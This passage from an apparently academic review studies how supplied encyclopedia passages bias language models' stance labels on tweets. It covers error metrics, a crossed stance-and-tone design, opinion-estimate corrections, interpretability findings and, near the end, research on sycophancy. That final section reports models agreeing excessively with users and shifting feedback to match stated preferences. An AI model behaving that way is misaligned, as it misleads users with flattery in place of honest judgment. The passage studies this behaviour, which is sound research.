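The following argument is inferred from the definition of HAR; Nguyen and Kim do not make it. Let $s$ be the passage's label, and consider the texts that a model does not label $s$ when it works without the passage. Let $q$ be their share of all texts, $a$ the fraction of them that the model labels correctly without the passage, and $b$ the fraction whose correct label is $s$. If the model labels one of these texts correctly, the correct label cannot be $s$, so $b \le 1-a$.

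Now suppose that some disturbance switches a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of these texts to $s$. The share of all texts that switch wrongly is $\varepsilon q(1-b)$ and the share that switch rightly is $\varepsilon q b$, so on average

$$\text{HAR} = \varepsilon q\,(1-2b) \;\ge\; \varepsilon q\,(2a-1)$$

This is positive whenever $a$ is above one half, so a model that classifies most of these texts correctly will lose more correct answers than it gains from random switches to $s$.

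The four models for which Nguyen and Kim computed the rates had accuracies between 58.7% and 83.6% without a passage. Accuracy on the relevant texts could be lower, but random switching would probably still make HAR positive in most of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. It is therefore not surprising that HAR was positive in all 12.

HAR can be positive even when the passage helps the model choose which labels to change. In the earlier example of 100 tweets, the model on its own gave 60 tweets a label other than "against". With the passage, it switched 20 of those to "against", 13 wrongly and 7 rightly, for a HAR of 0.06. Suppose that 12 of the 60 really oppose the target. Switching 20 at random would get about 4 right and 16 wrong, for a HAR of 0.12, so the model did better than chance.

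Calculating a separate rate for each group shows whether the switching looks random. The model switched 7 of the 12 opposing tweets (58%) but 13 of the other 48 (27%), while random switching would give about 33% in both groups. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) also calculates separate rates. In that study, four models answered questions, read six simulated peers' answers and then answered again. Harmful changes were counted as a share of the answers that were right at first, and beneficial changes as a share of those that were wrong.

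Their study included a control in which all six peers said they were unsure. With no peer answer to adopt, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers, compared with 63.0% when all six peers agreed on the same wrong answer.

### How noise can make NAR positive

NAR has a similar weakness, which also follows from its formula. Suppose there are $K$ labels and the model gives the passage's label to a share $p$ of texts without the passage. Adding the passage makes the model replace a random fraction $\lambda$ of its answers with labels drawn evenly from all $K$. Then

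$$\text{NAR} = \left[(1-\lambda)p + \frac{\lambda}{K}\right] - p = \lambda\left(\frac{1}{K}-p\right)$$

This is positive whenever, without the passage, the model chooses the passage's label for fewer than $1/K$ of the texts. If a model answers "favor" 15% of the time, a favorable passage that randomizes 30% of its answers has a NAR of $0.3 \times (0.333 - 0.15) = 0.055$. If the model answers "against" 60% of the time, a hostile passage that randomizes the same share of answers has a NAR of −0.08. A positive NAR for a label that the model already chose for more than $1/K$ of the texts would rule out this kind of noise as the explanation, but Nguyen and Kim report only averages for each model and dataset.

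On P-Stance, a passage can raise the share of both "favor" and "against" answers just by stopping a model from giving invalid "neutral" ones. NAR is then positive regardless of the passage's attitude.

A disturbance can also push answers toward one label. Niu and Zhang tried 15 prompting methods on the 187 hardest SemEval tweets and found that many of the methods simply moved answers from one label to another. One method, a simulated debate between cultural camps, produced 105 "favor" labels although only five of the tweets were supportive. Adding Wikipedia text lowered accuracy only from 58.3% to 57.8%, a net loss of one correct answer. But a small net change can still involve many changed answers. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, a 2025 study, irrelevant context changed 38% of Llama-3's answers and 48% of Mistral's, with little effect on overall accuracy.

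Some answers are also unstable to begin with. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, sampled models' moral judgments 21 times per question, put one of the answers into a conversation, and compared the next answer with and without a line of pushback. When they used an answer that the model gave only occasionally, an opposing opinion raised the rate at which nine of ten models abandoned it by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points. Lines with other content had nearly the same effect, because the models were mostly returning to their usual answer.

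The effect of opposing opinions was also about 40 points larger on questions where at least 4 of the 21 samples disagreed with the rest than on questions where all 21 agreed. Nguyen and Kim used single runs, so their results do not show which tweets were so borderline that any change to the prompt might have changed the label.

### What else changes with the passage

Using each model's own label for the passage's attitude makes sense if the perceived attitude is what matters, but the model's leaning can then affect the labels of both the passage and the tweets. Suppose a model tends to answer "favor" about Bernie Sanders when it is uncertain. It will probably label an even-handed entry on Sanders "favor" too. If the longer prompt then makes it less certain about the tweets, it will answer "favor" more often, and NAR will be positive even though the entry is neutral.

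A passage's stance and tone usually agree, and a model may not fully separate them even when asked for each in its own prompt. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) compared prompts that asked three models for stance, sentiment or valence (positive or negative emotion). Labels from the sentiment prompt matched human stance labels better than those from the valence prompt, but worse than those from the stance prompt. Asking for "sentiment" thus seems to produce a mixture of stance and emotion.

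Models answered "favor" more often when passages were longer, so if favorable passages also tended to be longer, length could explain some of the models' apparent adoption of the passage's stance. Evidence is mixed on whether length itself hurts performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses even when the added text was only whitespace. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), unrelated passages from books had almost no effect on most models.

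The topic of the added text may matter more than its length. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) added either related or unrelated documents of similar length to a document containing the answer to a question. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 76.3% with no additions, 76.7% with two unrelated documents and 73.7% with two related ones. The difference was less consistent for two other models, and the documents were far longer than an encyclopedia excerpt. Still, a passage on an unrelated topic may not be a sufficient control, because even a neutral passage about the target could distract a model more than an unrelated one.

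Small changes in a prompt's format can affect a model's answers. Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that changing only details such as spacing, capitals and separators, while keeping the meaning the same, could shift accuracy by up to 76 points, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing the separator between worked examples.

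Such extremes are a poor guide to Nguyen and Kim's experiment. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes much of the problem to prompts that specify the task poorly, whereas Nguyen and Kim's prompt states the task and lists the labels. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found the more capable model less sensitive to format, though still sensitive. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) finds that differences in accuracy between formats depend strongly on whether a program can read the answers, which is the same kind of problem as the invalid labels on P-Stance.

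But adding a passage to Nguyen and Kim's prompt also added a sentence calling the passage potentially helpful, and moved the tweet further from the answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such details can matter. It examines a benchmark that compares objections made before and after a model answers. At the benchmark's weaker levels, only the early objections named an alternative answer. When Gupta and colleagues added a version in which the late objections named one too, the timing effect reversed in three of five tests.

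### Crossing stance with tone

A better experiment would vary the passage's stance and tone independently. Researchers have used similar designs to study sentiment toward one part of a text. *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* (2020) describes a test that reverses a review's opinion of one aspect, such as the burgers, and separately reverses or exaggerates its opinions of everything else. For *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlink and their co-workers used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change what they said about one aspect, such as the food or the noise. Annotators then rated the sentiment toward each aspect and of the review as a whole.

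Work on political text has used parts of this approach. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* tests each of 200 statements with each of four party names and with no party, so every statement serves as its own control. Li and colleagues had a model change a tweet's tone while keeping its stance, but they used the rewritten tweets for training. No published study appears to have tested every combination of stance and tone in a supplied passage.

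Observational data are a weaker substitute. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, estimated how sentiment toward political topics affects whether people and models label news articles as left or right. The estimated effects were about two to three times as large for models without task-specific training as for human experts. But Chatterjee did not alter the articles, so other differences between them could contribute to the estimated effects. Llama-3.3-70B produced both the sentiment scores and one set of ideology labels, which is the same problem as having one model judge both the passage and the tweet.

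For each target, the crossed experiment needs seven conditions, all with the same tweets:

- no passage
- a passage of equal length about an unrelated target
- a neutral definition of the target, also of equal length
- a gloomy passage against the target
- a warm passage against the target
- a gloomy passage for the target
- a warm passage for the target

The earlier invented entries on school closures are examples of what the last four could look like. The warm entry against closures is warm about reopened schools, because a text can hardly be warm about closures while opposing them. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of a passage's overall tone, not of its tone toward the target.

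The table shows invented results for four models, as the percentage of tweets that each labels "against".

| Passage | Follows stance | Follows tone | Only distracted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Unrelated target | 30 | 30 | 42 | 33 |
| Neutral definition | 30 | 30 | 42 | 34 |
| Against, gloomy | 42 | 42 | 42 | 48 |
| Against, warm | 42 | 18 | 42 | 40 |
| For, gloomy | 18 | 42 | 42 | 36 |
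| For, warm | 18 | 18 | 42 | 28 |

With the gloomy passage that opposes the target, the first three models all go from 30% to 42%, a NAR of 0.12, so an experiment with only that passage could not distinguish them. Adding the warm passage that opposes the target makes it possible to tell the model that follows stance from the one that follows tone, and adding the unrelated passage makes it possible to identify the one that is only distracted.

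For the mixed model, write $y$ for the share labeled "against", with subscripts for the passage's stance ($A$ or $F$, against or for) and tone ($G$ or $W$, gloomy or warm). Each effect is an average of two differences:

$$\text{stance effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{AG}-y_{FG})+(y_{AW}-y_{FW})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(12+12)=12$$

$$\text{tone effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{AG}-y_{AW})+(y_{FG}-y_{FW})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(8+8)=8$$

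The gloomy hostile passage raises the mixed model's share by 18 points, from 30% to 48%. An unrelated passage accounts for 3 of these points, and a neutral definition of the target adds 1. The four opinionated passages average 38%, which is 4 points more than the neutral definition. The remaining 10 points are half of the stance effect, which is 6 points, and half of the tone effect, which is 4. A simpler experiment with only the gloomy hostile passage and the warm favorable one would show a 20-point gap, but there would be no way to divide it between stance and tone.

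Each condition should also be run in both orders, with the passage before the tweet and with it after. Order may be one reason Beck and colleagues found gains where Nguyen and Kim found losses. Gupta and colleagues found that moving an instruction about answer format from the objection to the question made one model give in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often, so one order is not enough even for comparing models. Sampling each tweet about 20 times without a passage would show which tweets the model labels inconsistently. Using several passages for each combination would keep one odd phrase from deciding the result, and leaving the words "favor" and "against" out of the passages would prevent a model from repeating them.

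### Checking the rewrites

The design works only if the passages differ as intended. People who do not know what stance and tone each passage was meant to have should label both, and check that the facts are the same across versions. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators check 540 of their revised messages in a similar way. For automated edits to reviews, *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) requires that sentiment toward the chosen aspect change while sentiment toward other aspects stays the same.

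The neutral definition needs checking too, because wording that seems neutral can still convey an attitude. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that even invented names, meant as a baseline for real politicians, introduced slight biases.

People checking rewritten passages can miss small changes in style. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how such changes affect tests of models that score text. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to switch its first letter between vowel and consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so comparing originals with rewrites made the first letter appear to affect the score. This false effect nearly vanished when they rewrote each review a second time, switching the first letter back to its original type, and compared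 the two rewrites.

The same method would work for Wikipedia passages. A researcher could have a model rewrite an entry to oppose the target, then rewrite that version to support it, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. This removes side effects of rewriting that occur in both directions, but it would not help if, say, hostile rewrites always came out longer than supportive ones.

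### What happens to an opinion estimate

Researchers often total the labels to estimate how many people support something. Suppose 60% of tweets support a policy and the rest oppose it. If a model recognizes a share $r$ of the supportive tweets and wrongly labels a share $f$ of the opposing ones "favor", the measured support is

$$m = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the true support. Without a passage, let $r=0.85$ and $f=0.15$. Measured support is then $0.85 \times 0.60 + 0.15 \times 0.40 = 57\%$. A hostile passage lowers $r$ to 0.75 and $f$ to 0.10, and measured support falls to $0.45 + 0.04 = 49\%$. Accuracy drops by only 4 points, from 85% to 81%, but a clear majority has become a minority. Labeling more tweets would not help, because the errors mostly go in one direction.

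The error can be larger when comparing targets. If a second, equally popular policy has a favorable encyclopedia entry that raises $r$ to 0.90 and $f$ to 0.25, its measured support is 64%. The two policies would then appear to differ by 15 points in public support solely because of their encyclopedia entries.

Errors of this size occur even without a passage. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested models on tweets about legalizing abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. Mistral and Qwen models labeled 43.9% as opposed, and Zephyr labeled 27.9%. All three used "none" too often. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), comparisons between groups are sound only if a model's errors average zero within each group. This is unlikely when different targets have different passages.

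If $r$ and $f$ are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) discusses it for content moderation:

$$\theta = \frac{m-f}{r-f} = \frac{0.49-0.10}{0.75-0.10} = 0.60$$

To estimate the two rates, a researcher needs human labels for a random sample of the same tweets and must run the model on that sample with the same passage. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a more general method that combines human and model labels. The method remains valid however biased the model is, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance of being chosen for human labeling. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) applies it to trends over time, where a model's overuse of some labels could otherwise look like a change in political attitudes.

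## How words in the context change a model's answer

No published study appears to have traced how a passage affects a model's internal processing during stance classification. Nguyen and Kim compared prompts with answers and suggested that future work look inside the model by examining attention heads.

Studies of other tasks suggest four explanations, and several could apply at once. In the table, "plausible" means that experiments found the process in a related task or that stance results support it indirectly. No experiment has yet shown that any of the four causes errors in stance classification.

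| Explanation | What would happen | Standing for stance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A label becomes more likely because the passage contains that word | Plausible |
| Shared representation | The model represents the attitudes of passage and tweet in the same way, and the two mix | Plausible |
| Lost ownership | The model detects the passage's attitude but assigns it to the tweet's author | Untested |
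| Invitation in the prompt | The model uses the passage as evidence because the prompt calls it helpful | Plausible |

### The closest attempt at tracing

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, studied models' own opinions. They asked four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families how strongly they agreed with 239 policy statements and with reworded versions of them. Some rewordings kept the meaning, and others reversed it, for example by adding "not". In up to 27% of the pairs where a model took a clear side both times, it switched sides when the meaning was the same or kept its side when the meaning was reversed.

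To find where the change occurred, they used *activation patching*:

1. Run the model on the original statement and save its internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way.
2. Run it on the reworded statement, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how much of the original answer returns.

Overwriting the output of a middle or late layer at the last token of the prompt worked best for restoring the original answer. The model computes its answer from the residual stream at that token, so replacing the stream late enough will restore the original answer whatever caused the change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the places they found are sufficient to restore the answer but need not be where the change started.

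Nguyen and Kim put the tweet before the passage. Attention heads carry information only forward, so the passage can't change the activations at the tweet's tokens. It can affect the answer only through its own tokens and those that follow, such as the list of labels. This order makes a more precise experiment possible. A researcher could save the activations from a favorable passage and patch them, sentence by sentence, into the model's run on a hostile passage of equal length to see which sentences change the model's answer.

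When the passage comes before the tweet, as in Beck and colleagues' prompts, it can also affect how the model processes the tweet. This order might help a description clarify an allusion in the tweet, though a model can also combine the two texts when it processes later tokens.

### Copying words from the context

*Contextual entrainment* is a model's tendency to give higher probability to any token that has appeared in its context. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, introduced the term after testing GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on factual questions. They might state that Japan is in Asia, then ask which continent Greece is on. For a token $t$, context $c$ and question $q$, they measured the change in its logit:

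$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t\mid c,q) - \text{logit}(t\mid q)$$

A word's logit rose when the word appeared in the context, whether the context was a related fact, an unrelated fact or even a single random word, such as "Promotion". The word's probability could rise 10 to 100 times, but it typically started between 0.00001 and 0.001, so most of these words remained unlikely answers.

Copying also depended partly on what the context said. The false statement that Japan is in Africa raised the logit of "Africa" more than the true statement that Japan is in Asia raised the logit of "Asia".

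Niu and colleagues then searched Llama-3.1-8B for the attention heads responsible. They trained a switch for each of its 1,024 heads, rewarding combinations that favored the correct answer over the copied one and turned off few heads. For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. The table gives average logits on test questions not used in the search.

| Condition | Correct capital | Capital named in the context |
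|---|---|---|
| All heads on, no context | 19.51 | 8.75 |
| All heads on, with context | 20.68 | 12.99 |
| 36 heads off, no context | 19.49 | 7.87 |
| 36 heads off, with context | 21.21 | 8.01 |

The context raised the wrong capital's logit by 4.24 with all attention heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 capital-city heads off. Turning off these heads had little effect on most other tasks. For other kinds of fact, the search selected about 3% to 11% of the heads.

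The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so copying narrowed its lead but usually didn't change the answer. Stance classifications may be easier to change, because the model chooses between two or three labels whose logits may be close together for an ambiguous tweet.

### Are the same heads responsible each time?

Niu and colleagues found different heads for different kinds of fact, which would make a general fix difficult. Two later studies found more overlap.

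Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the probability that a model would repeat a whole sentence from its context. They searched for attention heads separately on 16 kinds of fact and kept those selected in at least half of the searches. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of all heads in six models. Turning them off cut the average rise in log-probability per token from 2.02 to 1.11, while turning off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Turning off the shared heads also lowered accuracy without context by 2.3 points and raised accuracy with a distracting sentence by 3.8 points.

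Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, ran a separate search on each of 19 kinds of fact and another on a mixture of them. Each search selected 80 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the mixed search shared 33 heads with a single separate search, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one separate search, but this is weaker evidence of overlap because 19 random selections of 80 heads would include about 63 of the 80.

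Turning off the shared heads restored, on average, 146% of the lead that the correct answer had lost to the distracting word, so the lead ended up larger than it was without that word. Turning off heads chosen for each specific kind of fact restored 140%, and turning off heads that the separate searches rarely selected restored only 8%.

Both searches for these attention heads used factual questions. To test whether the same heads affect stance classification, a researcher could turn them off while a model classifies tweets accompanied by a slanted passage. The researcher would also need scores without the passage, because these heads might help the model use the tweet itself.

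### Larger models

Larger models can be less prone to copying false answers from the context but more prone to copying random words. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested the Cerebras-GPT family, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false answer to the question being asked, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", raised the false answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A random word in the context raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. Pythia, another old model family, showed the same pattern.

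Liu and Chu tested newer model families and found that larger models were less likely to repeat a whole sentence. In Qwen3, the average rise in log-probability was 3.91 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 3.35 for the one with 32 billion. Even the smaller rise makes each token about 28 times as likely.

Other sentences gained more in the larger models. After a statement supporting one opinion, a supportive answer to a different survey question gained 0.06 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.27 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The statement opposing the original opinion also gained more in larger models, so these models may be responding to the topic or style of the context rather than its attitude.

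### A prediction about "favor" and "against"

Every prompt in Nguyen and Kim's experiment lists the permitted labels just before the answer, so the model can copy a label from that list with or without a passage. A passage adds to this copying only if it also contains a label word. "Against" could easily appear, since an entry on face masks may say that they protect *against* infection.

Suppose the passage raises the logit of "against" by $\delta_A$ and that of "favor" by $\delta_F$. The odds between the two labels become

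$$\frac{P(\text{against}\mid\text{passage})}{P(\text{favor}\mid\text{passage})} = e^{\delta_A-\delta_F}\times\frac{P(\text{against})}{P(\text{favor})}$$

If copying raises the logit of "against" by 0.5 and leaves the other labels' logits unchanged, the odds of "against" are multiplied by 1.65. A tweet with a 40% chance of "against" and a 60% chance of "favor" then has a 52% chance of "against", which flips the answer, while a tweet that starts at 10% rises only to about 15%. Copying should therefore change the labels of ambiguous tweets first.

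A minimal pair of passages would test whether a model copies a stance word from the passage into its answer. One passage says that masks "protect against infection", and the other that they "prevent infection". Both favor masks, with the same tone and facts. If the first produces more "against" answers, the model is copying the word despite the passage's stance. A second pair could oppose mask mandates, with one version saying that voters "favor" repeal and the other that they "want" it.

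The researcher should also vary the capitalization of the labels, because Nguyen and Kim list them in capitals and a model usually has separate tokens for "AGAINST" and "against". The researcher could also replace the labels with neutral codes, such as "A" and "B". If answers still moved toward the passage's attitude, copying the label words could not be the reason.

Nguyen and Kim do not report how often their passages contain the label words. Copying those words could contribute to the shifts in answers they found, but it does not readily explain why hostile and favorable rewrites of the same entry affected Claude 3 Haiku so differently, unless the hostile versions used "against" much more often.

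### Distraction by irrelevant text

Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding one irrelevant clause to a grade-school math problem could substantially lower a model's accuracy, as Liu and Chu recount. Niu and colleagues proposed entrainment as a partial explanation. They also cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, *How Easily Do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, among work showing that distraction is a widespread problem for systems that retrieve documents.

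Texts described as "irrelevant" can be very different. For a question about which continent Greece is on, Niu and colleagues contrast a fact about the footballer Messi, the location of Japan, a false location for Greece and a nonsense sentence. None of these supplies the answer, but they may affect the model's answer differently.

Text in the context can improve a model's answer even when it doesn't contain the answer. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favored "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia came first, it favored "Spanish". The added sentence had no information about Argentina, but it made clear that the answer should be the name of a language. A short description of a stance target might help in the same way.

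Liu and Chu compared the base versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with versions further trained to follow instructions. Their results show how much this training can reduce distraction. The table gives average accuracy on factual questions.

| Context | Base versions | Instruction-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 80.3 |
| True statement about something else | 35.6 | 76.2 |
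| False statement about the subject of the question | 29.9 | 63.0 |

A true but unhelpful statement lowered the scores of the instruction-trained versions by about 4 points, compared with 32 for the base versions. The early findings thus overstate the problem for the kind of model researchers normally use to classify stance. Some of the problem remains, since GPT-5-mini also lost a few points in the *MUDDLE* tests when it was given related documents along with the one it needed.

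Distraction explains why a passage might lower accuracy, but not by itself why the errors would shift toward the passage's attitude. That shift would occur only if the attitude itself influenced the answer.

### A shared representation of tone

One possibility is that a model represents all positive or negative language in much the same way, whoever wrote it. One can picture the residual stream at a token as a point in a space with many dimensions. If tone corresponds to a *direction* in that space, the token's position along the direction tells how positive or negative the model's representation is. With $h$ for the residual stream and $d$ for a direction of length 1, the tone score is $h\cdot d$, and a researcher can remove it by replacing $h$ with

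$$h' = h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are small and old by current standards. One of the paper's five methods takes the average residual stream at positive adjectives and subtracts the average at negative ones. The other four methods gave similar directions.

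To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, they removed it at every token of movie-review sentences that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. A comma has no tone of its own, so the model must have gathered information there about the surrounding words. In short stories about people's likes and dislikes, the periods mattered more as the distance to the question grew. With 22 tokens of unrelated text after each sentence about a preference, changing the information at the sentence's period had 1.15 times the effect of changing it at the sentence's words.

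These results suggest how a gloomy encyclopedia entry could affect a stance label. The model may store a summary of each sentence's tone at its punctuation, and the entry's summaries lie between the tweet and the answer. An attention head that collects tone for the answer could draw on them along with the tweet's own tone. If the model also mistakes tone for stance, as in the errors Li and colleagues described, it would then treat the entry's gloom as evidence that the tweet opposes its target.

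Removing the tone direction from the model's activations at only the passage's tokens would test whether the passage's tone contributes to "against" answers. In Nguyen and Kim's prompt, the tweet comes before the passage, so the tweet's activations would not change. If the passage then produced fewer "against" answers, its tone would be part of the cause. Any remaining effect would be harder to interpret, because one direction does not capture everything a model represents about tone.

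In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Du, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events in four styles, such as formal and casual, and for four audiences, such as specialists and children. They then compared how Llama, Mistral and Gemma models internally represented each positive text and its negative counterpart.

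The average difference had nearly the same direction for new events as for those used to find it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 (1 means identical directions). But removing this direction from the differences for individual pairs left 83% to 91% of their length. These results are compatible because averaging cancels much of what is specific to each event and style.

The remainder was partly organized by style and audience. Du and colleagues added the part of it associated with a target style to Llama's activations while it wrote. A judge preferred the resulting text to a comparison text as a match for that style in 92.8% of trials, and the text kept the requested positive or negative outcome in 150 of 152 cases. A formal encyclopedia entry and a casual tweet may therefore share a tone direction but differ in much else. Du and colleagues did not test stance, and their alignment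 figures average over styles, so those figures do not show how similar formal and casual negativity are.

### Political perspective as a direction

A political passage might also affect the model through a representation of partisanship. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) reports that models represent political perspectives in a roughly linear form. Nguyen and Kim cite it as an example of the analysis of model internals they hoped others would do. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) refers to similar evidence.

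In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The model correctly identified the author's party 64.4% of the time when asked. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations would correctly rank a random pair of tweets, one from each party, about 94% of the time. Ranking pairs is a different measure from accuracy, but the result suggests that the model represents more about partisanship than its answers show.

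Pushing the activations along this direction changed what the model wrote. It completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for fair and effective coverage when pushed left, and with a warning about a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right. The effect was less consistent on other prompts. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was pushed, and only its choice of sources changed.

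Tam's experiment shows that an internal partisan signal can change a stance the model expresses, but Tam added the signal artificially. It is unknown whether an encyclopedia entry produces a signal strong enough to change the model's label for someone else's tweet. The direction may also reflect topics and style, because Republicans and Democrats write about different things.

### Keeping track of whose attitude it is

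A model could represent both attitudes correctly and still answer with the wrong one. To avoid this, it has to keep track of who holds each attitude and what it is about, which researchers call *binding*. According to *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), earlier studies found that attention heads capture relations between entities.

Tigges and colleagues studied a simple case in which a model matched feelings to the right people. In their stories, one person loves parties and another hates them, both receive an invitation, and the model has to predict how one of them feels. Attention heads in Pythia-2.8B drew mainly on the comma after that person's preference. Changing the information at the commas after the two preferences reduced the margin by which the model favored the right answer by 37%, about as much as changing the words before them.

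A stance prompt makes it harder for a model to track who holds which attitude, because the tweet's author is usually unnamed and the passage may report the views of critics and supporters alongside its own slant. A model that confuses these people might attribute a critic's attitude from the encyclopedia passage to the tweet's author.

Liu and Chu's survey experiment is weak evidence that attitudes can spread from one question to another. They asked six models for opinions, then asked again after showing them a statement that supported or opposed something in a different survey question. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed on the same side.

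| Opinion without a statement | After a supportive statement | After an opposing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 82.1 | 73.4 |
| Oppose | 54.9 | 63.6 |

In both rows, a statement from the other side lowered consistency by 8.7 points more than one from the same side did. But many answers changed even after a statement from the same side, so attitude accounts for only part of the change. The contexts came from just five survey questions, and Liu and Chu judged each answer's side by its similarity to two prepared statements, which is a crude measure. The models were also giving their own opinions, so the results do not show that they confused one person's attitude with another's.

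For stance, a researcher could put both texts in the prompt and ask about each in turn. If the model mixes up which stance belongs to which text, it should sometimes label the passage with the tweet's stance, as well as the reverse. Nguyen and Kim asked about the passage without the tweet, so they did not test this. A researcher could also name the writer of each text. If adding "Dana wrote this tweet" and "an encyclopedia editor wrote this entry" reduced the passage's influence, such a mix-up would be a likelier cause of that influence.

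### An invitation to use the passage

The model may also be doing what the prompt suggests. Nguyen and Kim's basic prompt describes the passage as helpful, which a cooperative reader could take to mean that the passage contains evidence about the answer. The most obvious evidence in the passage is the attitude it expresses toward the target.

Their chain-of-thought prompt still suggested that the passage was useful, because it paired the warning with an instruction to "integrate" the passage. The warning's failure therefore doesn't show what would happen without that suggestion.

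Nguyen and Kim tested Qwen2.5-32B and got the opposite result from Beck and colleagues, who used the same model. This makes the explanation plausible, but the wording of the prompt was only one of several differences between their experiments.

To test whether the way a passage is introduced changes its influence, a researcher could keep the passage and its position fixed and vary only the introduction. The first introduction would call the passage helpful, the second would call it background by a different author, and the third would add to the second that the passage's attitude is no evidence of the tweet's stance. Each introduction should be written in several ways, since models can also react to trivial changes in wording. If the framing matters, the passage's influence should weaken from the first introduction to the third, but if the model only copies words from the passage, the introduction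 should make little difference.

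## How the effect relates to sycophancy

A model that adopts the attitude of a supplied passage behaves much like one that shows *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree excessively with the user. Researchers have studied sycophancy far more than the effect of supplied passages. If both have the same cause, methods that reduce sycophancy may also keep passages from distorting stance labels, and findings about the internals of sycophantic models may apply to stance classification.

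### Training on approval

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. The usual explanation is that it comes from how companies train assistants. People compare pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer, a *preference model* learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its responses score well. If people like responses that agree with them, this process rewards agreement.

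Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 such comparisons. GPT-4 labeled the responses for 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose, although no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. For the hardest misconceptions in one test, the preference model used to train Claude 2 also scored a convincing sycophantic answer higher than a truthful explanation 45% of the time.

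A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), narrows the claim using three collections of human preferences. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

One of Sharma and colleagues' tests resembles stance classification. They asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and math solutions, and in some prompts the user said they liked or disliked the text. The comments became more positive or negative to match, although the text was the same. In this *feedback sycophancy*, as in Nguyen and Kim's experiment, an attitude expressed outside a text changes the model's judgment of it.

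A model cannot win approval from an encyclopedia entry, however, so if sycophancy is only an attempt to win approval, the passage's influence must have another cause. But Nguyen and Kim put the passage inside the user's message, named no source for it and called it potentially helpful, so a model could take it for the user's own view, or at least for something the user endorses.

### Agreement before approval training

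Perez and colleagues proposed the approval explanation in 2022, but some of their results fit it poorly. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the large models they tested already agreed with a user's stated opinion before any training on human feedback, and this training neither added to the tendency nor removed it. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning then increased some forms of sycophancy.

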